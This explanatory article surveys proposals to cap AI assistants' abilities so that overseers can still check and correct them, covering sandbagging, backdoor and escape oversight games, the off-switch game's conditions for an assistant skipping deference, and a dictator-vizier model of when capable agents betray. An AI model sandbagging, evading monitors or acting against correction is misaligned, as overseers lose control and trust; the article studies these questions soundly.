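# Limiting an AI assistant's abilities so that its overseers can keep control

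## What does it mean to keep an assistant less able than its overseer?

A capability limit is a deliberate reduction in what an AI system can do in some domain, such as hacking, persuasion or long-range planning. Developers mostly use such limits to keep people from doing harm with the system. Some designers propose also using them to keep an AI assistant at or below its overseer's level, at least in the domains where an unnoticed error or deception would do the most harm, so that the overseer can still judge the work and step in. An *assistant* here is an AI system that works for a person or organisation and should stay under their direction. The *overseer* is the person, team or second AI system that checks the work and can correct or stop the assistant.

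The clearest cases of an assistant that can write more than its overseer can read come from software. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate all of it into another programming language, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 50 automated workflows ran over 11 days, and that Claude wrote some 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. The pull request (a proposed change that someone approves before it joins the shared code) added more than a million lines. A person would have had to read about 60 lines a minute, day and night, to finish it in the same 11 days.

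Sumner did not try, and instead read samples of what the workflows produced, ran a test suite with a million automatic checks, and had at least two further copies of Claude review each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. One fault they caught shows why a human reader might miss such errors. The code called a software library to close a communication channel and then, at the end of the same block, released the memory that held the channel. But the library finishes closing a moment later, so it would have gone on using the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled cleanly and looked plausible, and a reader could spot the fault only by knowing how the library behaves. Sumner discloses that he works at Anthropic, and his examples are limited to bugs that the reviewers found, since nobody can list the ones they missed.

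One company's records show the same pressure in ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests there. The total number of pull requests tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, and the share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. There is little sign that human review became careless, since reviewers left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes and took about 20% longer to approve them. Developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) report that clean, professional-looking AI code tempts reviewers to approve it faster. The company's figures deserve more weight than these opinions, even though they cover only one firm.

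Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. The right limit depends on which of these problems the overseers have. Slowing an assistant down helps reviewers keep up with the volume, but it doesn't help them if they can't understand the code however much time they have.

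Another option is to replace the human reviewer. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that people catch surface faults but are unreliable at finding deep logical ones, and that coding agents should take over the inspection. Limiting an assistant's abilities is a response to much the same observation, but it changes the assistant rather than the reviewer.

### The capability gap

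The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between an assistant and its overseer on a given kind of task. The gap varies from task to task. Claude wrote code far faster than Sumner could read it, while Sumner decided what to build and how to organise the work. The gap also depends on who the overseer is. The copy of Claude that wrote a piece of code and the copies that reviewed it presumably had almost the same underlying skill.

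To keep an assistant less able than its overseer, a designer might limit it to what the overseer can do, or to what the overseer can reliably judge. The second limit is usually less strict, because people can often check work they could not have done themselves. For example, many people can check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved.

A little notation helps. Let *a* be the assistant's ability in some domain and *o* the overseer's, both on the same scale. The gap is *a* − *o*. An *overseer-relative limit* is a capability limit set by reference to the overseer, and it requires

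*a* ≤ *o* + *m*,

where *m* is a margin that the designer chooses: zero for parity, negative for an assistant that must stay strictly weaker. If the standard is judging, *o* stands for the hardest work that the overseer can dependably check. Real abilities do not line up neatly on one scale, so this is a way of thinking and not a recipe. It does make one feature plain, which is that the limit moves. Train the overseer, or give them better tools, and the assistant may become more capable too.

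A *misuse limit* is a capability limit that keeps users from doing harm with the assistant. It requires *a* ≤ *h*, where *h* is the level at which the assistant would make some harm too easy, and it does not depend on the overseer's ability, *o*. For example, a developer who blocks help with writing malware sets the same limit for a customer with an excellent security team as for a customer with none.

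Most limits in use in 2026 are misuse limits. They can still help an overseer by accident, since a model that lacks the skill to break into computers can't break into the software that monitors it either. But a misuse limit may apply only to the public version of a model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that AI companies use their strongest models internally before release, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that rules that begin at public release do not cover this use. The overseers of these models are the companies' own researchers. Bodkin and colleagues quote one of them, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who writes that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

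### Ability, disposition and access

A developer can restrict a model's ability (what it can do), its disposition (what it tends to do), or its access (what it has the permission and equipment to do). These restrictions can look the same from outside, because in each case the task does not get done, but they fail in different ways.

An instruction can change an assistant's disposition without reducing its abilities. Early in the Bun rewrite, several copies of Claude were working in the same folder, and some of them ran commands that set aside or threw away unsaved changes, including one another's. Sumner had the workflow rewritten to tell every copy never to use those commands. The copies still knew the commands and could have run them, and a different instruction would have led them to do so again. A refusal also reflects disposition. When a chat model declines to write a program for breaking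 into a server, it may well be able to write one, and a user who gets past the refusal with a cover story gets the program.

An assistant may lack access even when it doesn't refuse a request. For example, an assistant with no network connection may readily write a break-in program, but the program can't reach its target. If someone connects the assistant to the network, the attack can proceed, even though the model has learned nothing new.

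A system that has only ever processed facts about peptide chemistry is limited in ability itself. The example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarized by John Danaher for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Such a system couldn't break into a server even if someone persuaded it to try and connected it to a network, because it would lack the necessary information. Bostrom doubted that this ignorance would be dependable in a very intelligent system, because a narrow set of facts can imply a good deal about other subjects.

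A refusal shows only what a model did when asked in a particular way. Finding out what it can do takes *elicitation*, which means using prompting, tooling or further training to try to bring out the most it is capable of. This difference matters more to an overseer than to a company worried about its customers. If the overseer is worried that the assistant's dispositions may be bad, a limit that relies on its disposition to refuse gives little reassurance.

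### Sandbagging and pauses

*Sandbagging* means performing below one's real ability, whether by the model's own choice or because someone secretly trained it to. A sandbagging model may get the same low score on a test as a model whose abilities the developer has reduced, a limit the overseer can know about. But the sandbagging model still has the ability, and its score misleads the overseer. This is arguably worse than having no limit, since the overseer may then relax other precautions.

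A developer who pauses development stops building or training more capable models for a time, whereas one who sets a capability limit can continue but holds down chosen abilities in the resulting models. Some proposals fall between the two. Bodkin and colleagues mention one that would impose a waiting period before a newly built model may do AI research.

*Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, says capability control has the same weakness as slowing down AI research, because an unrestrained system can overtake a restrained one as soon as somebody else is less careful. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a restrained system might be nearly as useful as an unrestrained one, or might help people reach a more stable situation.

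### Turing, video games and Bostrom

The idea of a machine that does worse than it could is about as old as the study of AI. Turing (1950) described an imitation game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One objection was that the machine's perfect arithmetic would give it away. Turing answered that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

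When a machine can do sums correctly but makes errors to mislead its examiner, its behavior is closer to sandbagging than to the first example of a capability limit.

Video games came closer to this idea. A computer-controlled enemy can shoot with perfect aim, which is no fun for the player. In 2003 the game developer Lars Lidén published "Artificial Stupidity", a set of rules for making such characters worse on purpose. One rule is that an enemy should miss with its first shot. According to lecture slides from the University of Michigan, the miss gives the player a second to react and keeps the tension high. The handicap is fitted to a human ability, reaction time, and the human is supposed to win. The purpose was entertainment. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) later borrowed the phrase for a safety proposal.

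Bostrom brought deliberate handicaps into the discussion of how people might keep control of an AI far more intelligent than themselves. He divided the possible methods in two. *Motivation selection* tries to give the system goals that people would endorse, which is roughly what researchers now call alignment. *Capability control* tries to limit what the system can do, and it includes:

- boxing, which cuts down the system's contact with the outside world;
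- incentives, which arrange its surroundings so that cooperating pays;
- stunting, which hampers the system itself, for instance with slow hardware, less memory or restricted data;
- tripwires, which shut the project down if a test finds, say, an unexpected new ability.

The limits discussed here descend directly from *stunting*. According to IEET's summary, Bostrom saw a dilemma, because a system stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, but one stunted too little may find a way around its limits. He was thinking of a general superintelligence, however, while today's proposals mostly target particular domains. An assistant has many abilities at different levels, and a developer might limit its ability in hacking but not in chemistry. The discussion under *Superintelligence 13* raises the question of whether this makes the right amount of stunting easier or harder to find.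 It could be easier because developers have more abilities they can adjust separately, or harder because there are more ways for one ability to make up for the lack of another.

According to *Superintelligence 20*, a later part of the same reading guide, Bostrom sees capability control as a short-term measure and thinks people will eventually have to select the motivations of AI systems. On that view, limiting an AI's abilities supplements alignment and gives people more time to work on it.

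### Where a developer can set a limit

Developers can intervene in a modern assistant in more ways than by running it on slow hardware, but describing these ways requires some vocabulary. A language model consists largely of *weights*, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that determine how it turns one piece of text into the next. In *pretraining*, which produces most of the model's knowledge, the developer runs it over an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next word, or part of a word, more accurately. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter period of further training on chosen material, such as examples of good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A *classifier* is a program, often a smaller AI model, that sorts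 text into categories such as "harmless" and "suspicious".

A developer can set a limit at four points.

1. Before learning. With *data filtering*, the developer leaves material on a subject out of the training data. A related technique, *knowledge localisation*, lets the model see the material but trains it so that the knowledge collects in one part of its weights, which the developer can then delete.
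2. After learning. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove knowledge or skill from a finished model.
3. In the training objective. The developer changes what earns a high score, for example by rewarding only steps that the overseer can judge to be sensible, so that the model has less reason to learn strategies that nobody can follow.
4. In deployment. The model stays as it is and the developer controls what surrounds it. A classifier can block a request or trigger a *fallback*, which passes the request to a less able model. The developer can also withhold tools, or admit only certain customers.

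Filtering and unlearning are meant to reduce a model's abilities. Changing the training objective affects both its abilities and its disposition, since a model gets good at whatever training rewards. Deployment limits restrict access to a model's abilities, so they are the easiest to fit to a particular overseer. A company can use the same model for its experts and its trainees but give each group different permissions. Deployment limits are also the easiest to remove. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an *open-weight model*, so a user can run it without the classifier.

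## Why might an overseer want a less able assistant?

Other things being equal, an overseer would prefer a more able assistant because it gets more done. But writers on the subject have argued that greater ability can also make faults harder for the overseer to catch, weaken the assistant's reasons to accept correction, give it more opportunities for betrayal, and reduce the trust that others can place in it. These arguments come from different fields and don't all support the same kind of limit.

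### Catching faults

The simplest argument is that an overseer can correct only the faults they recognise, and an assistant that is more capable than its overseer in some domain will produce faults there that the overseer doesn't recognise. An overseer who wants to stay able to correct the assistant should therefore limit it to work whose faults they can recognise.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano designed a training plan around this condition. In his ALBA proposal, and in a later version called iterated amplification, a person starts by training an AI weaker than themselves. As the AI approaches human ability, the person uses several copies of it as helpers. This team, which should be more capable than any single copy, trains the next, slightly stronger AI. The plan depends on the team remaining more capable than the AI it is training at every step. In the formula *a* ≤ *o* + *m*,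 this means the margin *m* stays negative, and the assistant's ability may rise only after the overseer's has.

Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital, describes an assistant, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh can be less able than Arthur, but his ability then limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when Arthur could have found better ones.

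Hugh can raise this limit by judging Arthur's decisions under better conditions than Arthur has when making them. He can think for hours about a decision that Arthur makes in a second, use powerful computers and human helpers, or wait to see how things turn out. He can also judge smaller pieces of the work. In chess, he might rate each of Arthur's choices about which line of play to examine next, rather than the final move. Many such approved choices could together make Arthur a much better player than Hugh.

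The main reply to the argument is that all of these make checking work easier than doing it, as is already true of a sudoku. This reply works well when good work comes with a short proof that it is good, but a lot of work doesn't. The memory fault in the Bun rewrite was in code that compiled and looked right, and to be sure that a million lines contained no such fault, a reviewer would have to consider all of them. Only experiments can show how much more able than its overseers an assistant can be before they can no longer check its work reliably.

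*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which covers Christiano's work, describes a version of the reply that relies on spot checks. The overseer trains the assistant to explain its actions in any amount of detail, thoroughly evaluates a random sample of the explanations, and severely punishes any that seem subversive. The FAQ compares this to a tax auditor going through a company's expenses.

Suppose the overseer audits one action in 20 and recognises 80% of the subversive actions they audit. They then catch 4% of all subversive actions, so to deter subversion, the penalty has to be more than 25 times what the assistant stands to gain. If the overseer recognises only 10% of the subversive actions they audit, the penalty has to be more than 200 times the gain. If they recognise none, no penalty is large enough. Random audits save the overseer time, but they still depend on the overseer being able to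 recognise subversive actions.

A more capable assistant also makes the overseer's mistakes more dangerous. Christiano notes in the Arbital essay that Hugh, the overseer, may give high ratings to actions he doesn't understand, and that an assistant maximising his approval might find and take those actions. A weak assistant would find fewer of them. Christiano proposes that Hugh's approval also govern the assistant's internal reasoning steps, so that it doesn't look for his errors, but he lists as an open question whether anyone can realistically build such a system.

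The checking argument therefore supports limiting an assistant only in domains where bad work can look good to its particular overseer, even when the overseer has extra time and tools. It doesn't apply to sudoku, for example, because solutions are easy to check.

### Accepting correction

An overseer who spots a fault also needs the assistant to let them act on it. An AI system with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the objective once somebody has turned it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a different design, in which the assistant tries to maximise whatever its overseer values but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind, whose value to the overseer is *U*. This value may be positive or negative. The assistant can do one of three things:

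- act at once without consulting the overseer, which yields *U*;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, in which case the overseer either allows it, yielding *U*, or switches the assistant off, yielding 0.

Suppose the overseer never errs, and so allows the action exactly when *U* is positive. Waiting then yields *U* or 0, whichever is larger, so its expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], where E means the average over the assistant's beliefs about *U*. An assistant that doesn't wait has to choose before it knows *U*, so the most it can expect is max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting is never worse, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least *U* and at least 0. It is strictly better if the assistant believes *U* could be either positive or negative. The overseer's decision then gives the assistant information it lacks, so the assistant does better by leaving the off switch alone.

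Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose an action is worth +10 if good and −10 if bad, and the overseer decides wrongly 20% of the time. Let *p* be the assistant's confidence that the action is good. Acting at once has an expected value of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. If the assistant defers, the overseer allows 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, so the expected value is 8*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 2.

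| Assistant's confidence | Acting at once | Deferring to an overseer who errs 20% of the time | Deferring to an overseer who never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

The assistant stops gaining from deferring once its confidence passes 80%. More generally, if the assistant's confidence is *p* and the overseer errs at a rate *e*, deferring yields 10(*p* − *e*). This is better than acting only when 1 − *p* is greater than *e*, meaning that the assistant is more likely to be wrong than the overseer is.

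An assistant might defer to its overseer only while the overseer is the better judge of its proposals. As the assistant grows more capable, it is less likely to err, and unless the overseer improves too, the assistant will eventually have no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. This is an argument for limiting an assistant's abilities relative to its overseer's.

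The more harm a bad action would do, the more confident the assistant must be before acting is better than deferring. If a bad action does 100 units of harm instead of 10, then at 95% confidence acting yields 4.5 on average and deferring yields 6.6. Deferring remains better until the assistant is nearly 98% confident.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the overseer makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the overseer allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone overseer. By this formula, someone who errs 20% of the time when *U* is −10 would wrongly allow an action about once in a million times when *U* is −100. That is hard to believe of a person reviewing code, since a disastrous fault can be as difficult to see as a trivial one.

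When the assistant's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring comes to

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the overseer becomes more willing to allow an action as the action's value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the overseer overrules what the assistant would otherwise do. The assistant has more reason to defer the more uncertain it is and the more discerning the overseer is, and less reason the stronger its opinion about the action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the bell curve and the formula for human error as typically unrealistic. It works out the assistant's choice for any pattern of belief and error, and finds the choice depends on only five statistics.

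The game covers a single decision, and the overseer's choice is the assistant's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. A more capable assistant would presumably have more such sources. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who see only part of the situation.

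This game justifies limiting the assistant only if the assistant's confidence might be misplaced. The assistant is on the overseer's side, so if its 95% confidence is accurate, the overseer loses 1.5 per decision by making it defer. But a less able assistant can be overconfident too. Suppose it is right 60% of the time but believes it is right 95% of the time. It will act on its own and earn 2 on average, when deferring would have earned 4. A developer who reduces an assistant's knowledge but not its confidence could therefore make it less willing to accept correction when it most needs it.

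The developer could instead leave the assistant's abilities alone and make it less certain, but this has a drawback too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the assistant produces the most value when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Adding more uncertainty gives it more reason to defer but lowers that value, and the loss is larger when the assistant has more actions to choose from.

### What obedience costs

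An assistant that always obeys can do no better than its orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed what a person loses over a series of decisions when their assistant always obeys. At each step, a person gives a robot an order, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing, and the robot must infer their preferences from the orders.

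Milli and colleagues define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as the average extra reward it earns by making its own choice instead of following the order. They prove that the best possible robot never has a negative advantage, and that it obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. When the person makes more mistakes, the advantage takes longer to appear because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want, but it eventually grows larger because the robot has more mistakes to avoid.

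These proofs assume that the robot has a correct model of the features the person might care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot models with too many or too few features. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model left some features out disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one.

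Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks for each one whether any preferences it can represent would make that order sensible. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

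Obedience is a disposition, not an ability, so these results don't show that anyone should make the robot less able. They do help in weighing the benefits of a limit against its drawbacks. Holding an assistant to its overseer's level sacrifices the most usefulness when the overseer is least able. The reason to accept that loss is that the assistant may be wrong about what people want in ways that nobody has noticed.

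### Loyal ministers and competent ones

An assistant may also have aims that conflict with its overseer's. "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, studies a human version of this problem and offers an explanation of why dictators so often appoint mediocre ministers. In outline, a plotter invites the dictator's vizier, or chief minister, to join a conspiracy. The vizier gains if it succeeds and suffers if it fails. A competent vizier is better at telling which plots will succeed, so he can join only those. An incompetent vizier can't tell which ones will, and he remains loyal because joining a plot blindly is a bad bet. A dictator who fears betrayal may therefore prefer the worse minister.

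For example, suppose that 40% of plots would succeed with the vizier's help, that joining a successful one gains him 10, and that joining a failed one costs him 20. A vizier who can't tell which plots would succeed expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 from joining, so he stays loyal. If he instead judges plots correctly 90% of the time, a plot that looks promising to him has about an 86% chance of success, and he expects to gain about 5.7 by joining it.

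With these numbers, a vizier becomes disloyal once his judgement is more than 75% accurate. An improvement from 74% to 76% would turn a vizier who never joins a plot into one who joins every plot that looks promising. The dictator could also raise the penalty. If the penalty for a failed plot is 40, the vizier stays loyal until his accuracy reaches about 86%.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the model's two authors called it a "toy model", which can illustrate how something works but is often no use for precise estimates. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) offers another explanation, in which the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and which takes into account what else he could do if he left. By analogy, an AI assistant able to copy itself to another company's computers would have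 somewhere else to go, which is a reason to limit that skill in particular.

The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a model in which the subordinate can try to replace the ruler. That is closer to what people fear from a very capable AI than a vizier joining someone else's plot is.

The dictator's argument carries over to an AI assistant only under certain assumptions:

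1. The assistant has aims that its overseer doesn't share, and betrayal would advance them. If designers can build assistants with no lasting goals outside the tasks that people give them, there is nothing for a betrayal to achieve.
2. It weighs its chances, and failure would cost it something that matters to its aims, such as a shutdown or retraining. An assistant that would betray its overseer whatever the odds is not made loyal by incompetence, although its attempts are more likely to fail.
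3. The skill that makes it useful also makes it a better judge of when betrayal would work.
4. The overseer can't tell a loyal assistant from a disloyal one. Otherwise they could simply choose a loyal one that was also highly capable.

None of these is certain for today's assistants. The third is probably the easiest for a developer to change. A vizier needs much the same political judgement to serve a ruler as to betray him, but an assistant can write good software without knowing how its overseers monitor it. The argument therefore supports limiting what an assistant knows about its own supervision more than it supports making the assistant worse at its job.

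Generally incompetent subordinates are also dangerous for the person in charge. In a later paper, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression raises the stakes for a dictator, who then puts more weight on loyalty than on competence. They connect this with disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop a terrible decision. An overseer with a weak assistant likewise loses someone who might have caught the overseer's mistakes.

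### Having one's hands tied

The arguments so far treat a limit as a drawback that the overseer accepts for safety. Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, argues that being less capable can make an agent more successful. She starts from the well-known fact that a negotiator who can't make further concessions may get a better deal, and argues that the same thing happens whenever one agent has to trust another. Others offer more to an agent when they know it can't harm them in certain ways, so it may end up better off than an agent that can.

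One of her examples, a ride out of a desert, is a standard puzzle in decision theory. A driver finds a stranded traveller with no money on him, and will take him to town only if the traveller is sure to pay on arrival. The driver will leave behind a traveller who could easily break his promise to pay, but will take one who can't bring himself to break it.

People also learn about one another from faces and voices, which they can't fully control. They expect a friend who has been kind for five years to stay kind, because people find it hard to become someone completely different. Grace thinks an agent without these limitations would be harder to trust.

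She applies the same reasoning to employment. A firm might prefer a human accountant to an extremely capable AI because only the human is certain to be unable to hack the firm's accounts. Suppose the AI would save the firm $100,000 a year and the human $80,000, but the AI had a 1% chance each year of emptying an account holding $5 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, which reduces the AI's value to $50,000 a year, so the firm would do better to hire the human.

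A limit can make customers more willing to choose an assistant only if they know about it. They mostly have to rely on tests and the developer's word, and a model that deliberately underperforms on tests could pass for a limited one. The limit must also be difficult to undo. Customers have less reason to trust an assistant restrained only by an instruction, which someone can rewrite, than one that lacks the ability. The incentive to choose a limited assistant is strongest when the customer is also the person an assistant might harm. If the losses would fall on strangers, the customer may well choose the more capable assistant anyway.

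Grace suggests that AI may already be better than people at lying smoothly, switching between personas and hacking, to its own disadvantage. An accountant needs none of these abilities, so her argument supports narrow limits. She also says she knows of no case where a creature alone in the universe would benefit from being less capable.

### Can the less intelligent direct the more intelligent?

An overseer who could direct a much abler assistant would have little need to limit it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, disagree about whether this is possible. According to Antena 3's *„Este un dezastru”*, which relays a New York Times interview with LeCun, Hinton and Bengio warned soon after ChatGPT's release that AI was becoming too powerful and could threaten humanity's future, but LeCun thought their fears absurd.

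Hinton has said in interviews since 2023 that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The example he usually gives is a baby, whose crying gets its mother to do what it needs. He attributes this to mothers' evolved instincts, and in 2025 he proposed that developers try to build similar instincts into AI.

LeCun answers that people direct others who are smarter than themselves all the time. At a summit in India in February 2026, he described future AI systems as smarter assistants that people will manage (Panda, 2026, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*). He said that leaders need to attract people smarter than themselves because this makes them more productive, and that in universities it is really the graduate students who teach the professor.

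These examples do show that someone can direct a more intelligent person. But a graduate student usually wants a degree and a good reference, works among people of similar ability, and is only modestly ahead of the professor in one subject. The dictators in Egorov and Sonin's model also lead people, but they avoid talented subordinates because little else protects them from betrayal. The mother in Hinton's example and the graduate students in LeCun's accept direction because of what they want. The dispute therefore depends less on the size of the gap in intelligence than on whether developers can give AI systems dependable motives, or surround them with institutions that work as well as those around people.

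LeCun also denies that a dangerous gap exists or will suddenly appear. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October 2026, called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He expects AI to improve gradually across different fields, and thinks that with proper safety standards, developing it is safer than building jet aircraft. If he is right, overseers have less need for a limit now and should have time to notice when they need one. His forecast doesn't help settle whether they could direct a far more intelligent system once it existed.

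*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports an interview from earlier the same month in which LeCun discussed recent incidents involving rogue AI agents. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), he blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated computer environments that are supposed to contain such agents. That is a failure to restrict access, and the obvious remedy is better sandboxes. But an agent also needs some skill to find and use a leak, so limiting its hacking ability could still help when a sandbox fails.

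## How far can an assistant exceed its overseer before checking fails?

Several groups have measured how well a weaker overseer checks a stronger AI. They mostly use language models for both roles, on questions with known answers, so they can run thousands of trials and see who was right. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt. "Scalable oversight" means methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems.

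### Turning a rating gap into a success rate

Engels and colleagues treated oversight as a game between a *Guard*, the overseer, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get something past the Guard. They had up to 14 language models play both roles against one another and rated each model separately in each role.

The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

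1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Suppose the Guard has a rating of 1000 and the Houdini 1200. The exponent is then 0.5, so the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 24%. Its chance would be 50% if the ratings were equal and about 9% if the Houdini were 400 points ahead.

These ratings measure skill at a single game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assumed that a model needs some minimum general ability to play a game at all, that its game rating then rises in a straight line as its general ability increases, and that the rating levels off once the model plays about as well as anyone can. The slope of the line is how many points a model's game rating rises for each extra point of general ability.

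The slope can matter as much as the gap. Take an overseer with a general rating of 1200 and an assistant with 1400. Suppose a model at 1200 has a rating of 1000 as a Guard and 900 as a Houdini, because the game is easier for the Guard. The overseer's chances then depend on how much the assistant's extra 200 points of general ability help it as a Houdini:

| Houdini points gained per general point | Assistant's rating as Houdini | Overseer's chance of winning |
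|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1000 | 50% |
| 1 | 1100 | 36% |
| 2 | 1300 | 15% |

### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues found quite different slopes in the four games they studied. In Mafia, five villagers use discussion and votes to try to identify the one player who is secretly a killer. More capable models were better in both roles, but improved more as villagers than as killers.

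In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it gives a wrong answer to one chosen input but still passes its usual tests, and the Guard inspects the code. The Houdini's slope was steep and the Guard's was nearly flat. More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but the Guards caught these about as easily as the ones that weaker models wrote. In this game, limiting the assistant's coding ability would make sabotage rarer without making the remaining cases easier to spot.

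In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a third, the Guard, picks a winner without seeing the source material. More capable Guards did better on most of the question sets, but more capable debaters did no better, as one would expect when the two work against each other.

The fourth game, Wargames, is a role-play in which one AI, the Houdini, tries to escape from a fictional company and another, the Guard, tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the Houdini escaped. More capable Guards did better, but more capable Houdinis did not, perhaps because all the models tried similar strategies. The narrator's tendency to reuse story elements may also have affected the results. For example, a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot site, appeared in 12% of the games.

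Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general points above the overseer. Their estimates were 9.4% in Wargames, 10% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. The Debate figure is only slightly above the 50% a judge would score by tossing a coin.

These estimates also go beyond the data, because the weakest and strongest models were only 274 points apart and no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest Houdinis did little better than 50% against the weakest Guards. The estimated fall to 10% assumes that the lines stay straight beyond the range tested. The models had also been told to play their roles, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The direction of the slopes is therefore better evidence than any of the percentages.

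### Checking in steps

The 400-point estimates already allow for the overseer getting help from a chain of models. The overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which checks a stronger one, and so on up to the assistant, and every check has to succeed.

Smaller steps make each check easier but add chances to fail. Suppose both slopes are 1, the Guard has a 300-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and the assistant is 400 general points above the overseer. If the overseer checks the assistant directly, the assistant leads by 100 points and the overseer succeeds 36% of the time. With one model halfway between them, the Guard leads by 100 points in each check. It wins each check 64% of the time and both 41% of the time. Four steps raise the success rate of each check to 76%, but all four succeed only 33% of the time.

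If the Guard's advantage is only 100 points, adding the halfway model lowers the chance of success from 15% to 13%. Chains therefore help most in games that already favour the overseer. Christiano's training plan also proceeds in steps, but it requires the overseeing team to stay more capable than the AI at each step.

### Teaching a stronger student

Before these games, researchers had studied whether a weak model could teach a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this with a large model as the student. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out, the method has three steps:

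1. Train a small model on correct answers, and measure its accuracy. This is the teacher.
2. Train a large model on the teacher's answers, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

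A student that only copies its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have after training on correct answers scores 1. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a teacher with 70% accuracy whose student improves from 60% before training to 75% after. If training on correct answers would have brought the student to 80%, it scores 0.5 because it has recovered half the gap between 70% and 80%. A student can overtake its teacher because the two models have learned different things, which the paper studies in 12 pairs of models.

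On most of the 22 language tasks Burns and colleagues tested, student models did better when training also strengthened their confidence in their own predictions, which makes them less likely to copy the teacher's mistakes.

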